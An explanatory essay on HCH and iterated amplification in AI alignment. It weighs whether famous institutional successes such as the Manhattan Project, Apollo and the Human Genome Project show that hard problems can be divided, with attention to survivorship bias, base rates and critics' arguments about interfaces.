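# Survivorship bias, project failure rates and the argument from successful institutions to HCH

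## HCH and the argument from human institutions

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a hypothetical procedure for answering hard questions. A person receives a question and a limited time to answer it. She may pass parts of the question to copies of herself, who may in turn divide their parts among further copies. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Several proposals would train a system to give, as nearly as possible, the answers HCH would give, so their value depends on how good those answers would be.

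Nobody can test HCH by running it, because the full procedure needs an endless supply of identical people. Supporters and critics argue instead from things they can observe, and human organizations are the most readily available example. Large organizations have divided up work to achieve things that no member could have done alone. Sceptics reply that the famous successes are a selected sample and that large projects usually go wrong. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many such projects there were, how many of them failed, and whether HCH resembles any of them.

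### How HCH answers a question

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described HCH in a January 2016 blog post, which he republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagined a man called Hugh who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. Asking the machine therefore amounts to asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask another copy, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment, suggested the recursive acronym.

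A small example shows the mechanics. Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, supposed that someone has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and does not know. She asks three sub-questions:

- How do you measure solubility? By how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
- How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? 360 grams.
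- How much sugar dissolves in a litre of water? 2 kilograms.

She compares the two amounts and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. Christiano's version has only one layer of helpers. In HCH, a separate copy of the person answers each sub-question, and a copy who did not know the figure for sugar could ask sub-questions of her own. The resulting branching structure is the HCH tree. Writers on the subject call the splitting and recombining factoring a problem, or decomposition.

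Even here the parts have to fit together. The two amounts are comparable because both sub-questions specify a litre of water. The interface between two parts of a divided job is the information about one that is needed to make the other fit with it. Here it is one short phrase, but for a harder question it could be most of the problem.

The procedure also needs a way to stop. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, so does his copy, and no one ever does any work. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, described a policy of answering whatever you can and splitting the rest into smaller questions. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it if he had three intermediate results, and ask for each. The copy who gets the first of them might need three simpler results, and the copy below might be able to prove one outright. Each copy then returns the proof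 to whoever asked for it. Different branches might prove the same result thousands of times without knowing it, which is wasteful but harmless. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that if the questions never become simple enough to answer directly, the definition does not determine a single set of answers. "HCH" is also a family of procedures, one for every choice of person and time limit, so a claim about what HCH can do is incomplete unless it specifies both.

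### The ideal and the trained system

Christiano first offered HCH as a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment". It was the best he had, though he thought it had plenty of problems. Its practical use came through iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A developer who trains an AI system has to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and for some tasks, such as setting economic policy, no person can do so within a reasonable time. Iterated amplification is meant to build up the missing judgment in stages.

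At each stage a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model then learns to predict the team's answers. At first the model produces nonsense, so the person works alone on questions easy enough for one person. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it for the sub-questions of slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), calls these two steps amplification (the person with helpers outperforms the model) and distillation (the model learns to match that team quickly and with less computation). After two rounds the model imitates a person who consults imitations of a person, and after many rounds it imitates something like a deep tree of people.

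HCH is the limit of this process. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), training would reach that limit only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any real model falls short, sometimes by a great deal. Rafael Harth gives the example of chess in *A guide to iterated amplification and debate*. An HCH tree could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but a trained model would have to find shortcuts, and for perfect chess there may be none. So a proof that HCH can do something would not settle whether a trained system can. It is safer to infer that if HCH cannot answer a question, training a model to imitate HCH will not help.

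Even a fairly shallow HCH tree would need too much labour to build with real people. A tree with ten levels, in which each person works for a day and asks ten sub-questions, would take about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years of one person's labour. In 2018 a reader asked Christiano what the hardest problem was that this set-up could solve. Christiano guessed that it was something like getting from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could also pass along pointers to material they had not read themselves. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

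Christiano had raised much the same difficulty himself. In *Capability amplification*, he asked how copies of a person who has never learned calculus, each working for one day, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no copy could understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He called this a hard problem and did not claim to have solved it. Much of the later disagreement about HCH is about this case.

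Early experiments with the training method did not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned them almost as fast as when the researchers supplied the right answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers chose tasks for which they could write one. They acknowledged this limitation and turned to organizations for evidence about what people can do.

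### The argument and its weak steps

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that coordinating several copies of a model is like organizing a team of people, and that organizations often do much better than individuals in many domains. They took this as support for their key assumption, which was mild. A team of copies had only to beat a single copy by some margin, and ten percent would be enough. Cotra made a similar comparison with chief executives, who can produce orders of magnitude more per day by delegating to a large team. Both remarks are brief, and the argument has to support a stronger claim when the problems are very hard. The full argument is as follows.

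1. Organizations whose members each have limited time and knowledge have solved problems that no member could have solved alone.
2. They did so by factoring: they split the problem, gave the parts to different people and combined the results.
3. HCH factors problems too, and with far more workers than any organization has.
4. So HCH can probably solve very hard problems.

Premise 1 is secure, because a single real case proves that something can happen, however many other attempts fail. The problem is the word "probably" in line 4, because a list of successes doesn't show how often attempts succeed. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population by the members that survived or succeeded, because the others are no longer visible. For example, a visitor who looks only at the restaurants that have lasted thirty years in a town will think the restaurant trade is safe. Similarly,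 a history book would describe the same ten celebrated projects whether organizations had attempted twelve such problems or a thousand, so a reader couldn't tell from those projects whether the success rate was 83 percent or 1 percent.

The argument lacks a base rate, which is the share of all cases of a given kind that turn out a certain way, counted before anyone looks at the details of a particular case. If 30 of the 100 bridges a country has built opened late, the base rate for late opening is 30 percent.

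Selection can also weaken premise 2. Histories of successful projects tend to credit the way managers divided the work. But failed projects also had departments and work packages, and if they divided their work just as carefully, the division does not explain why the others succeeded. Selection also happens before a project starts. Sponsors are more likely to fund a problem that somebody has already seen how to split, and an intractable one may never become a project. Even a complete register of projects, including failures, would therefore contain too many divisible problems, whereas HCH would have to take whatever questions its users need answered.

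Premise 3 raises a different issue, the choice of reference class, which is the group of past cases used to set a base rate for a new one. The planner of a city tram line can compare it with earlier tram lines or with railways of every sort, and may get two quite different forecasts. It is far from clear which class HCH belongs to, or whether it belongs to any, because its workers, unlike employees, are copies who share one set of aims. Even a perfectly unbiased sample of organizations would not show whether HCH resembles them closely enough for their base rate to apply.

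Records of large projects usually show what a project cost, but seldom whether it solved its problem. The usual measure is the cost overrun, the amount by which actual cost exceeds the estimate at the decision to build, as a percentage of that estimate. A tunnel that a government approves at 2 billion dollars and finishes at 3 billion has a cost overrun of 50 percent, or a cost ratio of 1.5, but trains may run through it perfectly well. An overrun is evidence that the planners misjudged the job, which bears on how well people can foresee the parts of a large task and the connections between them. However, the base rate of overruns does not measure how often projects fail to solve their problems.

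### Some, usually, every

People who cite successful organizations as evidence for HCH often fail to distinguish between three conclusions that need very different evidence: that HCH can solve at least one hard problem, that it will usually solve a hard problem, and that it will solve every sub-problem of a given task.

The weakest hardly depends on organizations. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a non-profit that studied ways of dividing up reasoning, notes that a scheme with recursion and pointers is computationally universal. Each worker can carry out a single step of a computer program and pass on the result, so a large enough tree can run any program. The perfect chess player is an example. HCH can therefore solve some very hard problems, provided that somebody knows a program that solves them, but nobody knows one for most of the questions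 people would like to ask HCH. Organizations provide further evidence because they show people solving problems for which there was no recipe at the start.

Only a base rate can support the word "usually" in line 4's conclusion. A list of celebrated cases is not enough, however long it is. The base rate has to count failures as well as successes, and it has to come from a reference class that is defensibly similar to HCH in the respects that matter.

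Published accounts of amplification often rely on an even stronger assumption. Hubinger writes that the approach should be able to compete with other AI systems as long as a person can "always" break a complex task she cannot solve into easier ones. He names flashes of insight as a possible exception. If some tasks need them and a tree of people cannot reproduce them, the approach fails on those tasks. One of the requirements Cotra lists is that some human experts, given assistants and unlimited time and memory, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. According to Harth's guide, progress may stop if the person cannot reduce questions at one level of difficulty to questions at the level below, even if every other level works well.

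How much damage a single failure does depends on the task. Ought uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. One worker might compute 300 times 5,019 while others compute the rest, and if any of them makes an uncaught mistake, the total is wrong. Christiano and colleagues preferred the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system, which splits into questions about usefulness, cost and possible risks, each with many sub-questions. A poor estimate of maintenance costs makes the comparison somewhat worse but may not change which design is chosen.

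If a task has 100 sub-problems, all of them necessary, and workers solve each independently with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 sub-problems, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. HCH could use some of its unlimited labour for checking, which would raise the probability of solving each sub-problem, and Ought accordingly held that a workable scheme must increase reliability as well as capability. However, checking does not help with a sub-problem that no worker can solve or split.

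## The case that institutions show large problems can be divided

The people who developed HCH and related schemes rarely argued at length from the example of organizations. Their comparisons with teams that outperform individuals and with chief executives who delegate are a sentence or two each. When they explained their optimism more fully, they mostly gave other reasons. The fuller argument from institutions draws on the growth of companies and a few famous projects.

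### What the early supporters claimed

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano cited two large advantages as reasons to think people could turn a weak question-answering system into a better one. They start from a system only slightly weaker than the one they want, and they can spend a whole day improving on answers that it gives in one second. Neither advantage involves organizations, which he brought up only when he turned to experiments. In these experiments, the weak system is a person who thinks for an hour, and the task is to combine many copies of her into something stronger. Christiano described this as "the fully general problem of organizing human collaborations".

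He expected limited help from studying companies and governments. The obstacle he found most interesting was working with concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand, and he thought the usual approaches to collaboration mostly didn't address it. He gave mathematical proof as his example of hard reasoning built from simple steps.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that he felt fairly optimistic about a person who could think for a very long time. Such a person might well outperform anyone alive today. He added that amplification also requires the thinking to happen in a particular structured way. Organizations could be informative about this requirement because their members constantly hand unfinished thinking to one another, which someone thinking alone for twenty years never has to do.

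Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* starts with an employer who gives a capable person two weeks to work out how to invest 100,000 dollars for the greatest social good. More time helps until the person runs out of hours or reaches the limit of their ability, after which the employer might hire a group. The employer must then decide who does what and how they communicate, and needs some reason to believe that the tenth or hundredth person will improve the answer. Ought noted that this problem includes much of organization design, and made it more tractable by assuming that all workers are well motivated, have the same background knowledge and leave for good after about 15 minutes. Such a worker could judge whether two sentences imply a third, or find one way the first step of a plan might go wrong.

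Ought asked whether enough tasks of this size, properly combined, could solve any cognitive problem as well as any other method could. Formally, this requires a single procedure *f* such that, for every task *x* and every rival method *g*, some number *n* of these short contributions makes *f*'s answer at least as good as *g*'s. The rival methods include every institution people have built or will build. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that no such procedure exists. If one did, people with 15 minutes each could do any work that now takes years of learning. Ought kept the goal anyway, because a scheme that fell short might still scale well in practice. Ought used institutions here as a standard for the scheme to meet and did not offer them as evidence that it would.

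AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, suggested that human organizations may be a kind of superhuman intelligence, though it also gave several reasons why the analogy with AI is limited. If the suggestion is right, groups made up only of ordinary people are already more capable than any of their members, which is close to what HCH requires.

### Companies and small teams

Later supporters argued more directly that groups obviously accomplish things individuals cannot. In their view, bureaucracy wastes some of the effort, but the benefit of having more people often outweighs the waste, and much of that benefit comes from different people working on different parts of the same task.

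Some supporters point to the start-ups funded by Y Combinator, an American firm that invests in very young companies. They say that a start-up's exit value, roughly what it is worth when its early investors can sell, rises about in line with its number of employees, and that practically every company with an exit above 100 million dollars has more than 100 employees. If coordination problems in large teams cancelled the benefit of extra people, we would expect exit values to level off as teams grew.

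Critics reply that companies may employ many people because they are already valuable. Google used its enormous earnings from search to hire many people who do not work on search. Once a few people have built a profitable product, the company gains from each new employee who brings in more than she costs, even if she only takes over routine work from the founders. Value and headcount would then rise together even if five people had solved the hard problem. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for a billion dollars in 2012. That is a single case, but small companies with large valuations may be more common than they seem because they have fewer employees to talk about them.

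I would not put much weight on exit values in either direction, because they don't measure the right thing.

A hundred people have a hundred times as many working hours as one person, so they naturally produce more. But HCH has to solve a problem without any worker doing a large share of it, and a start-up's sale price does not show whether one founder spent six years on the part that mattered.

The supporters' case holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about large teams. Suppose that output grows only with the square root of team size, so that 100 people produce ten times as much as one. That might disappoint an employer paying 100 salaries, but HCH has no salaries to pay, so it would be enough for total output to keep rising as people are added.

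Small teams are the least disputed case. Even some people who think HCH would work badly expect a few copies of themselves to do much better than one. But the argument requires every increase in size to help at least slightly, from an individual to a small team, then to a medium-sized team, then to a large one, even though members may have just 15 minutes. Everyday experience supports the first step, at least for colleagues who have more time than that. For the later steps, supporters need examples of very large groups.

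### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is probably the most popular example. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* describes the result as a "near-miraculous achievement" and criticizes the almost weekly calls for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power or global warming. The project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first bomb exploded in a test less than three years later.

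Nobody could have given Groves a serious estimate at the start. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, recounts a meeting in October 1942 at which Groves asked scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He hoped to hear 25 or 50 percent, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

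The Manhattan Project divided its work into three jobs that went on at once. Some sites separated uranium 235, the useful form of uranium, which is only 0.72 percent of the natural metal. The chemical company DuPont built a plant at Hanford to make plutonium, an alternative material, and a laboratory at Los Alamos designed the bomb. But within each job, the leaders paid several groups to try different methods. Two processes for separating uranium ran side by side, and Los Alamos worked on several bomb designs. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the programme, warned in 1942 that dropping a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

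The chance of success is calculated very differently for parallel attempts and divided work. If three methods each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If a job has three necessary parts, each with the same independent chance, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.3³, or under 3 percent. The benefit of further parallel attempts soon shrinks, with a fourth method adding about ten percentage points and a fifth about seven. Lenfle reports that early research at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, also found little to gain beyond three or four.

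By the spring of 1944 even this strategy was in trouble. The preferred bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another. Neither uranium process had reached the necessary enrichment, so the project lacked enough suitable uranium for the gun. In April Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium, whose atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a different machine. A plutonium gun would therefore fizzle before its two pieces met, and the project had no other workable design for plutonium.

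Two changes rescued the enrichment effort. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested adding a third way of enriching uranium, which the project had discarded at the beginning and which a physicist was developing separately for the Navy. It couldn't do the whole job, but it could enrich the uranium slightly and feed the other plants. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to run uranium through all three processes in turn. Lenfle explains that the former competitors fit together so easily because each produced uranium 235, at different levels of enrichment, and nothing else passed between them. The interface between the processes was therefore extremely simple.

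The other change was to the bomb's design. Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos in two weeks around implosion, which only a small group had been pursuing as a backup. Conventional explosives would squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and the squeeze had to be almost perfectly even. Many of the scientists did not know the necessary physics well, and they attacked each question with several overlapping methods. They tested the bomb successfully on 16 July 1945.

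According to Lenfle, none of this would have been possible without leaders who could supervise the entire project. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see all of it. Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium for its scientific staff, who were eager to know how their specialized work fitted with everyone else's. Groves thought the meetings were more useful for raising morale than for sharing information.

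The uranium story gives some support to HCH. A worker who received three short reports, each giving the enrichment that one process could take in and put out, might well notice that the processes could form a chain. The plutonium story is less favorable, because a measurement of the material ruined the main plan for a bomb, and somebody had to understand enough about both the material and the plan to see this. In an HCH tree, workers would have to pass the result up to someone responsible for both branches, who would have to send it down again as new questions, without losing the detail that made it important.

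Lenfle and Christoph Loch's *Lost Roots* (2010) draws a broader lesson from the Manhattan Project and other ambitious projects of that period. These projects attempted things that were impossible at the time, so nobody could lay out the solution in advance. They succeeded by combining parallel trials with trial and error. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes their account of teaching this history to experienced project managers, who reacted with distaste. For the argument about HCH, this history means that the Manhattan Project's success can't be credited entirely to factoring. HCH could also make parallel attempts, and far more of them, but copies of one person would probably tend to overlook the same things.

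### Apollo and the Human Genome Project

Apollo is a better example of planned division. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. At the peak some 400,000 people worked on the programme, most of them for contractors. NASA's early estimate was about 20 billion dollars and the final cost was about 25 billion, roughly 25 percent more. James Webb, who ran NASA, is usually said to have raised his staff's figure substantially before sharing it, so the estimate may owe more to political judgment than to accurate forecasting.

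NASA had to decide what the parts were before it could assign most of them to companies. Engineers argued for more than a year over whether to fly one enormous rocket directly to the Moon, assemble a ship in Earth orbit, or leave the main ship in lunar orbit and send down a small lander. NASA chose the lander in 1962. Grumman could then build it while North American Aviation built the main ship and other companies built the stages of the rocket. Engineers wrote documents specifying how each company's hardware would connect to another's, and neither company could change the connection alone. A programme office at NASA headquarters, led by the air force general Samuel Phillips from late 1964 until the first landing, kept all the parts consistent.

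Apollo shows that people can divide the work of building an extremely complicated machine among hundreds of thousands of workers and make the pieces fit. It also shows how much may depend on how the problem is first divided. In HCH, the person at the top would have to choose that first division in her limited time, although she could ask copies of herself to compare the options.

The Human Genome Project divided its work the most cleanly of the three. It aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. American planners expected it to take 15 years from 1990 and cost 3 billion dollars. It finished in 2003, two years early, for about 2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The finished sequence still lacked about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that other researchers completed in 2022. Twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing, and about 2,800 researchers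 shared credit for the main paper on the finished sequence.

The Human Genome Project's laboratories cut DNA into overlapping fragments, worked out roughly where each belonged, and shared them out. Software then joined the fragments by matching the letters at their ends. A team reading part of chromosome 21 needed to know almost nothing about chromosome 7. The centres agreed to publish new sequence within a day, and the funding agencies and heads of the largest centres coordinated the rest. A private company, Celera, competed with the public project. It used a different method of assembly but also drew on the public data, and the two published draft genomes in the same month of 2001.

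The workers here divided mostly labour. Frederick Sanger and his colleagues had published the basic method of reading DNA in 1977, long before anyone divided up the genome. The Manhattan Project began after physicists had discovered fission and worked out that a chain reaction was possible in principle. Both projects still had a great deal to invent, especially the Manhattan Project. But they started from discoveries that individuals and small groups had already made, and a user of HCH might want it to make those discoveries too.

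### Why one success is enough

None of these complications affects the argument's first premise, that organizations have solved problems no member could have solved alone. A single success is an existence proof, which shows that something can be done but not how often it will be. Roger Bannister proved that a human being could run a mile in under four minutes when he did so in 1954, regardless of how many runners had tried and failed. Apollo likewise proved that 400,000 people can divide a job and finish it.

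Existence proofs are also useful against more specific doubts. Apollo shows that coordination does not always break down above a thousand people. The Manhattan Project shows that people can divide a project whose solution is unknown at the start, at least when they can change the division as they learn. These successes give critics some reason to specify which feature of a problem makes it indivisible, since size and novelty alone evidently do not.

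However, the success of Los Alamos proves only that people can solve a very hard problem under the conditions there. Its staff worked on the project for months or years, talked to one another and attended the colloquium. Their success would prove the same for HCH only if workers with little time and little context could reproduce whatever the longer-serving staff contributed, and that is the point in dispute.

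Critics of HCH can therefore accept all these examples. A production line is enough to show that some problems divide well, and they already agree with that. They doubt whether a task that matters, such as working out how to make advanced AI safe, can be completed without meeting a sub-problem that people cannot split without missing something crucial. Ought similarly asked about every task, so one indivisible problem would be enough to make the answer no. But a failed project does not prove that its problem was indivisible, since the sponsors may have run out of money, or the managers may have chosen a bad split when a good one was available.

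## The case that the successes are a selected sample

Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project appear in arguments about HCH because they worked. Sceptics therefore ask what the list leaves out, and whether some problems are too tightly connected to divide.

### What survivors can teach

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, made the general argument in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn partly by watching other organizations, but they can watch only those that have survived so far, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of these. Denrell calls this the undersampling of failure. It makes people too optimistic and makes risky practices look better than they are.

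His argument depends on only two assumptions: some practices produce more variable results than others, and firms with very bad results disappear. In an example with 200 firms, 100 are cautious and end up worth 10 million dollars each. The other 100 each bet everything on one product, and half of these end up worth 20 million and half worth nothing. The average is 10 million in both groups, so the bet does not raise a firm's expected value.

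Then the worthless firms close. A visitor surveys the remaining 150, finds that the bold firms are worth 20 million each and the cautious ones 10 million, and concludes that boldness doubles a firm's value. The same bias can hide harm. If only 30 of the bold firms had succeeded, the average for all 100 would have been 6 million, less than for the cautious firms, but the visitor would still see bold survivors worth 20 million each.

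Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over people who doubted them. Denrell thought that people who fail spectacularly need the same qualities. A founder who gives up early, or who can't persuade anybody to invest, doesn't lose much money.

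Denrell concludes that people who study existing organizations will find compelling but potentially misleading evidence for several common practices. Decisions made on little information will look better than careful ones, and concentrating a firm's resources will look better than spreading them. He argues that survivors are the wrong sample for judging these practices, not that the practices are always bad.

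Committing early to one way of dividing a problem may well be a gamble. It lets thousands of people start work, but a bad division can waste much of what they do. NASA settled on its lunar lander in 1962, and the decision now looks like a model of good planning. We would be less likely to hear of a programme that committed just as early to a worse plan. Someone who based the instructions for workers in an HCH tree on famous projects might therefore copy a gamble that happened to succeed.

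Krakovsky adds that Denrell thinks missing data is only part of the problem, since statisticians can often correct for it. People also describe the same decision as visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Knowing about the bias may not protect people much from it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized experiment that showed people successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. Participants then bet on a new firm, and the examples swayed their bets even though they acknowledged that the examples were biased. Readers who know that Apollo is a special case may still be more confident in HCH after hearing about it.

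### Three filters on the evidence

Three filters affect which organizations people hear about when they argue over HCH.

Organizations choose work they expect to be able to divide. One participant in an online discussion of HCH asked whether big companies work on factorable problems by definition, since they would otherwise have no reason to hire more people. It isn't true by definition, because managers can be wrong about what will divide, but their expectation is enough to bias the sample. A drug company with 50 chemists to spare will more readily ask them to screen 100,000 compounds than to think of a new theory of a disease, because the screening can be divided into 2,000 compounds per chemist.

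Failed projects also disappear. Companies with unsuccessful strategies either close or change course, which makes the old strategies harder to study. Companies tend to promote managers with good results and remove the others, so ambitious juniors have mostly lucky or able people to imitate. In research, the leaders of a programme that misses its goal have a strong incentive to redefine the goal afterwards as one they reached.

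Finally, the people who write histories prefer successes. Even if all the files of a failed project survive in an archive, somebody has to want to read them. Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures too, and they said no, because they were interested in success. *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) gives the extreme case of 1,000 start-ups, of which 999 fail almost unnoticed and one becomes as large as Google and is talked about by everyone.

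### Correcting a remembered success rate

Suppose that organizations have made 200 attempts at very hard problems and that 20 succeeded. If people remember 80 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures, they remember 16 successes and 9 failures. The success rate is then 64 percent among the attempts they remember, compared with 10 percent among all attempts.

| | Attempts | Share remembered | Remembered cases |
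|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Failures | 180 | 5% | 9 |
| Total | 200 | | 25 |

Someone who counts the remembered cases finds 16 successes in 25, or 64 percent. Dividing each count by the share that people remember gives 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 successes and 9 ÷ 0.05 = 180 failures, so the true rate is 20 successes in 200 attempts, or 10 percent.

Using odds makes the calculation shorter. Hirshleifer and Plotkin define upside salience as the chance that others observe a success divided by the chance that they observe a failure. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. Multiplying the true odds of success, 1 to 9, by 16 gives the remembered odds of 16 to 9.

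Hirshleifer and Plotkin use this ratio in a model of firms that decide one after another whether to try a risky project. Each firm looks at the visible results of earlier firms without allowing for the missing failures. As a result, firms may never abandon a bad project, though they would be certain to do so eventually if they could see every result.

In the example above, 16 of every 25 visible results are successes. Suppose that firms give up once they have seen two more failures than successes. Under the model's formula, the chance that they ever give up is (9/16)², or about 32 percent, so there is a 68 percent chance that they continue forever with a project that fails nine times out of ten. Waiting for more examples therefore does not help if the same filter applies to all of them.

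The correction is hard to use because nobody knows what share of failures people remember. If it were 10 percent instead of 5, the nine remembered failures would imply 90 failures in total, and the success rate would be about 18 percent. If it were 2 percent, they would imply 450, and the rate would be about 4 percent. A researcher could estimate the share by taking a list made before the results were known, such as a funding agency's register of approved projects, and checking what share of its failures appear in later histories.

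The method doesn't work when a list contains no failures, because zero divided by any share is still zero. But the absence of failures from a list is weak evidence that there were none. If people remember each failure with an independent probability of 5 percent, then all of 14 failures will be forgotten about half the time. The usual list of three or four celebrated projects is therefore compatible with many forgotten failures.

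The correction also leaves out problems that never became projects. Suppose the 200 attempts came from 1,000 problems that people wanted to solve, and sponsors passed over the other 800 because nobody could see how to divide them. Users of HCH might ask about any of the 1,000. If HCH did as well as the organizations on the 200 and solved none of the rest, its success rate would be 2 percent. It might do much better, but the 10 percent figure is no evidence that it would.

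None of this affects the existence proof. The 16 remembered successes would still have happened if there had been 10,000 failures.

Selection can also mislead sceptics, because the press is more likely to cover failures than successes. A list of notorious failures is therefore as suspect as a list of triumphs. Suppose that 180 of 200 ordinary building projects go well, and that reporters cover 80 percent of the failures and 5 percent of the successes. The public then hears of 16 failures and 9 successes, which suggests a success rate of 36 percent when the true rate is 90 percent.

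### Why good interfaces may be scarce

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and one of HCH's most persistent critics, argues from the scarcity of good interfaces rather than from project counts. He thinks people find it hard to divide a problem cleanly unless somebody has already discovered how, and that anyone who could do it reliably would make a great deal of money. That large organizations still work so badly suggests to him that hardly anyone can. Ought ran a relay experiment in which people took short turns at programming problems, and he saw its poor results as exactly what experience of companies would predict.

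Wentworth's *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* begins with a car dealership. The marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones, so a customer's call about an advertised car confuses them. Nobody is hiding the information, but the two departments don't sit together or talk very often, and someone would have to put it into a form the salespeople could use.

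Another of Wentworth's examples is a lawyer and a business owner drawing up a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. People have had good reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he sees no general solution.

The contract seems the more troubling example for HCH. The dealership could probably fix its problem with a daily list of advertised cars. But in the contract case, the owner does not know which facts about her business matter legally, and the lawyer does not know what to ask to bring them out. A worker in an HCH tree who writes a sub-question is in much the same position as the owner, because she has to decide what her helper needs to know before she understands the part of the problem she is handing over.

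Wentworth also argues that some work is impossible to delegate. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, so asking for help in choosing leaves her with the same problem. Writing the original question is another example, because the words a person writes down are already an imperfect version of what she wants to know. Software developers often see this when a customer explains the whole job in reasonable detail, without trying to divide it, and the programmers still build the wrong thing.

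Defenders of HCH reply that workers could ask about anything ambiguous and have many teams check one another's interpretations. This would catch many misunderstandings, but not one that nobody noticed. Wentworth doubts that watching the system run would reveal such a misunderstanding. A user who doesn't know to ask a crucial question won't notice that the workers are failing to ask it.

I find the explanation more convincing than the evidence for how widely it applies. Wentworth says he developed these ideas while working in and around organizations that were trying to grow, where he wanted to understand particular things that had gone wrong, so his sample was selected for trouble. The argument about money is also weaker than it looks, because a way of dividing work that wastes 90 percent of employees' time is useless to a company but might still work for HCH.

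Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, bases a related objection on his time on engineering teams. He accepts that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could. In his experience, though, they have to explain things to one another constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. In his last job he often sketched a project's algorithms, read the specifications of its lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. He wasn't especially good at all of these, but sometimes the best solution to a laser problem is a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip goes away once somebody realizes the users need something slightly different.

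Byrnes thinks a project would collapse if a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time replaced the original ten. As an invented example, suppose an engineer needs 30 hours to learn enough about the whole device to be useful. Ten engineers with 100 hours each would have 700 useful hours between them. A hundred engineers with ten hours each would have the same 1,000 hours in total, but they would all run out of time while still learning, and adding a million more like them would not change this.

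This is one engineer's experience, and other kinds of work may need less shared knowledge. But an outsider would count Byrnes's ten-person team as a success at solving a hard problem by dividing it up, even though the team relied on overlapping knowledge that workers with 15 minutes each could not build up.

### Does every sub-problem have to divide?

If a single unsolved sub-problem can stop HCH, long tasks look unpromising. If a task has 50 necessary sub-problems and workers have an independent 95 percent chance of solving each one, their chance of solving all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

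But suppose that HCH's workers make three independent attempts at each sub-problem and can recognize a correct answer. They then fail on a sub-problem only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The probability of solving all 50 rises to about 99 percent.

The gain depends on both conditions. If the workers can't check an answer directly and must take the majority answer of three, they get each sub-problem right about 99.3 percent of the time, and the whole task succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If the attempts are not independent, the gain may be even smaller. Copies of one person could easily make the same mistake three times, which would leave the whole task's chance of success at 8 percent.

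How much retries help also depends on why workers fail 5 percent of the time. The calculation with retries assumes that workers can solve every sub-problem but occasionally slip. Suppose instead that the tree can't divide or solve 5 percent of sub-problems, and that workers never slip on the others. A task with 50 sub-problems again has an 8 percent chance of success, and no number of retries will improve it. Even if only 1 percent of sub-problems are impossible, the chance of success can't rise above 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent.

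In an organization's success rate, a project that fails because an engineer made an arithmetic mistake counts the same as one that fails because nobody could divide the central problem. To learn which kind of failure is more common, a researcher would have to look at what happened when people tried the same sub-problem again.

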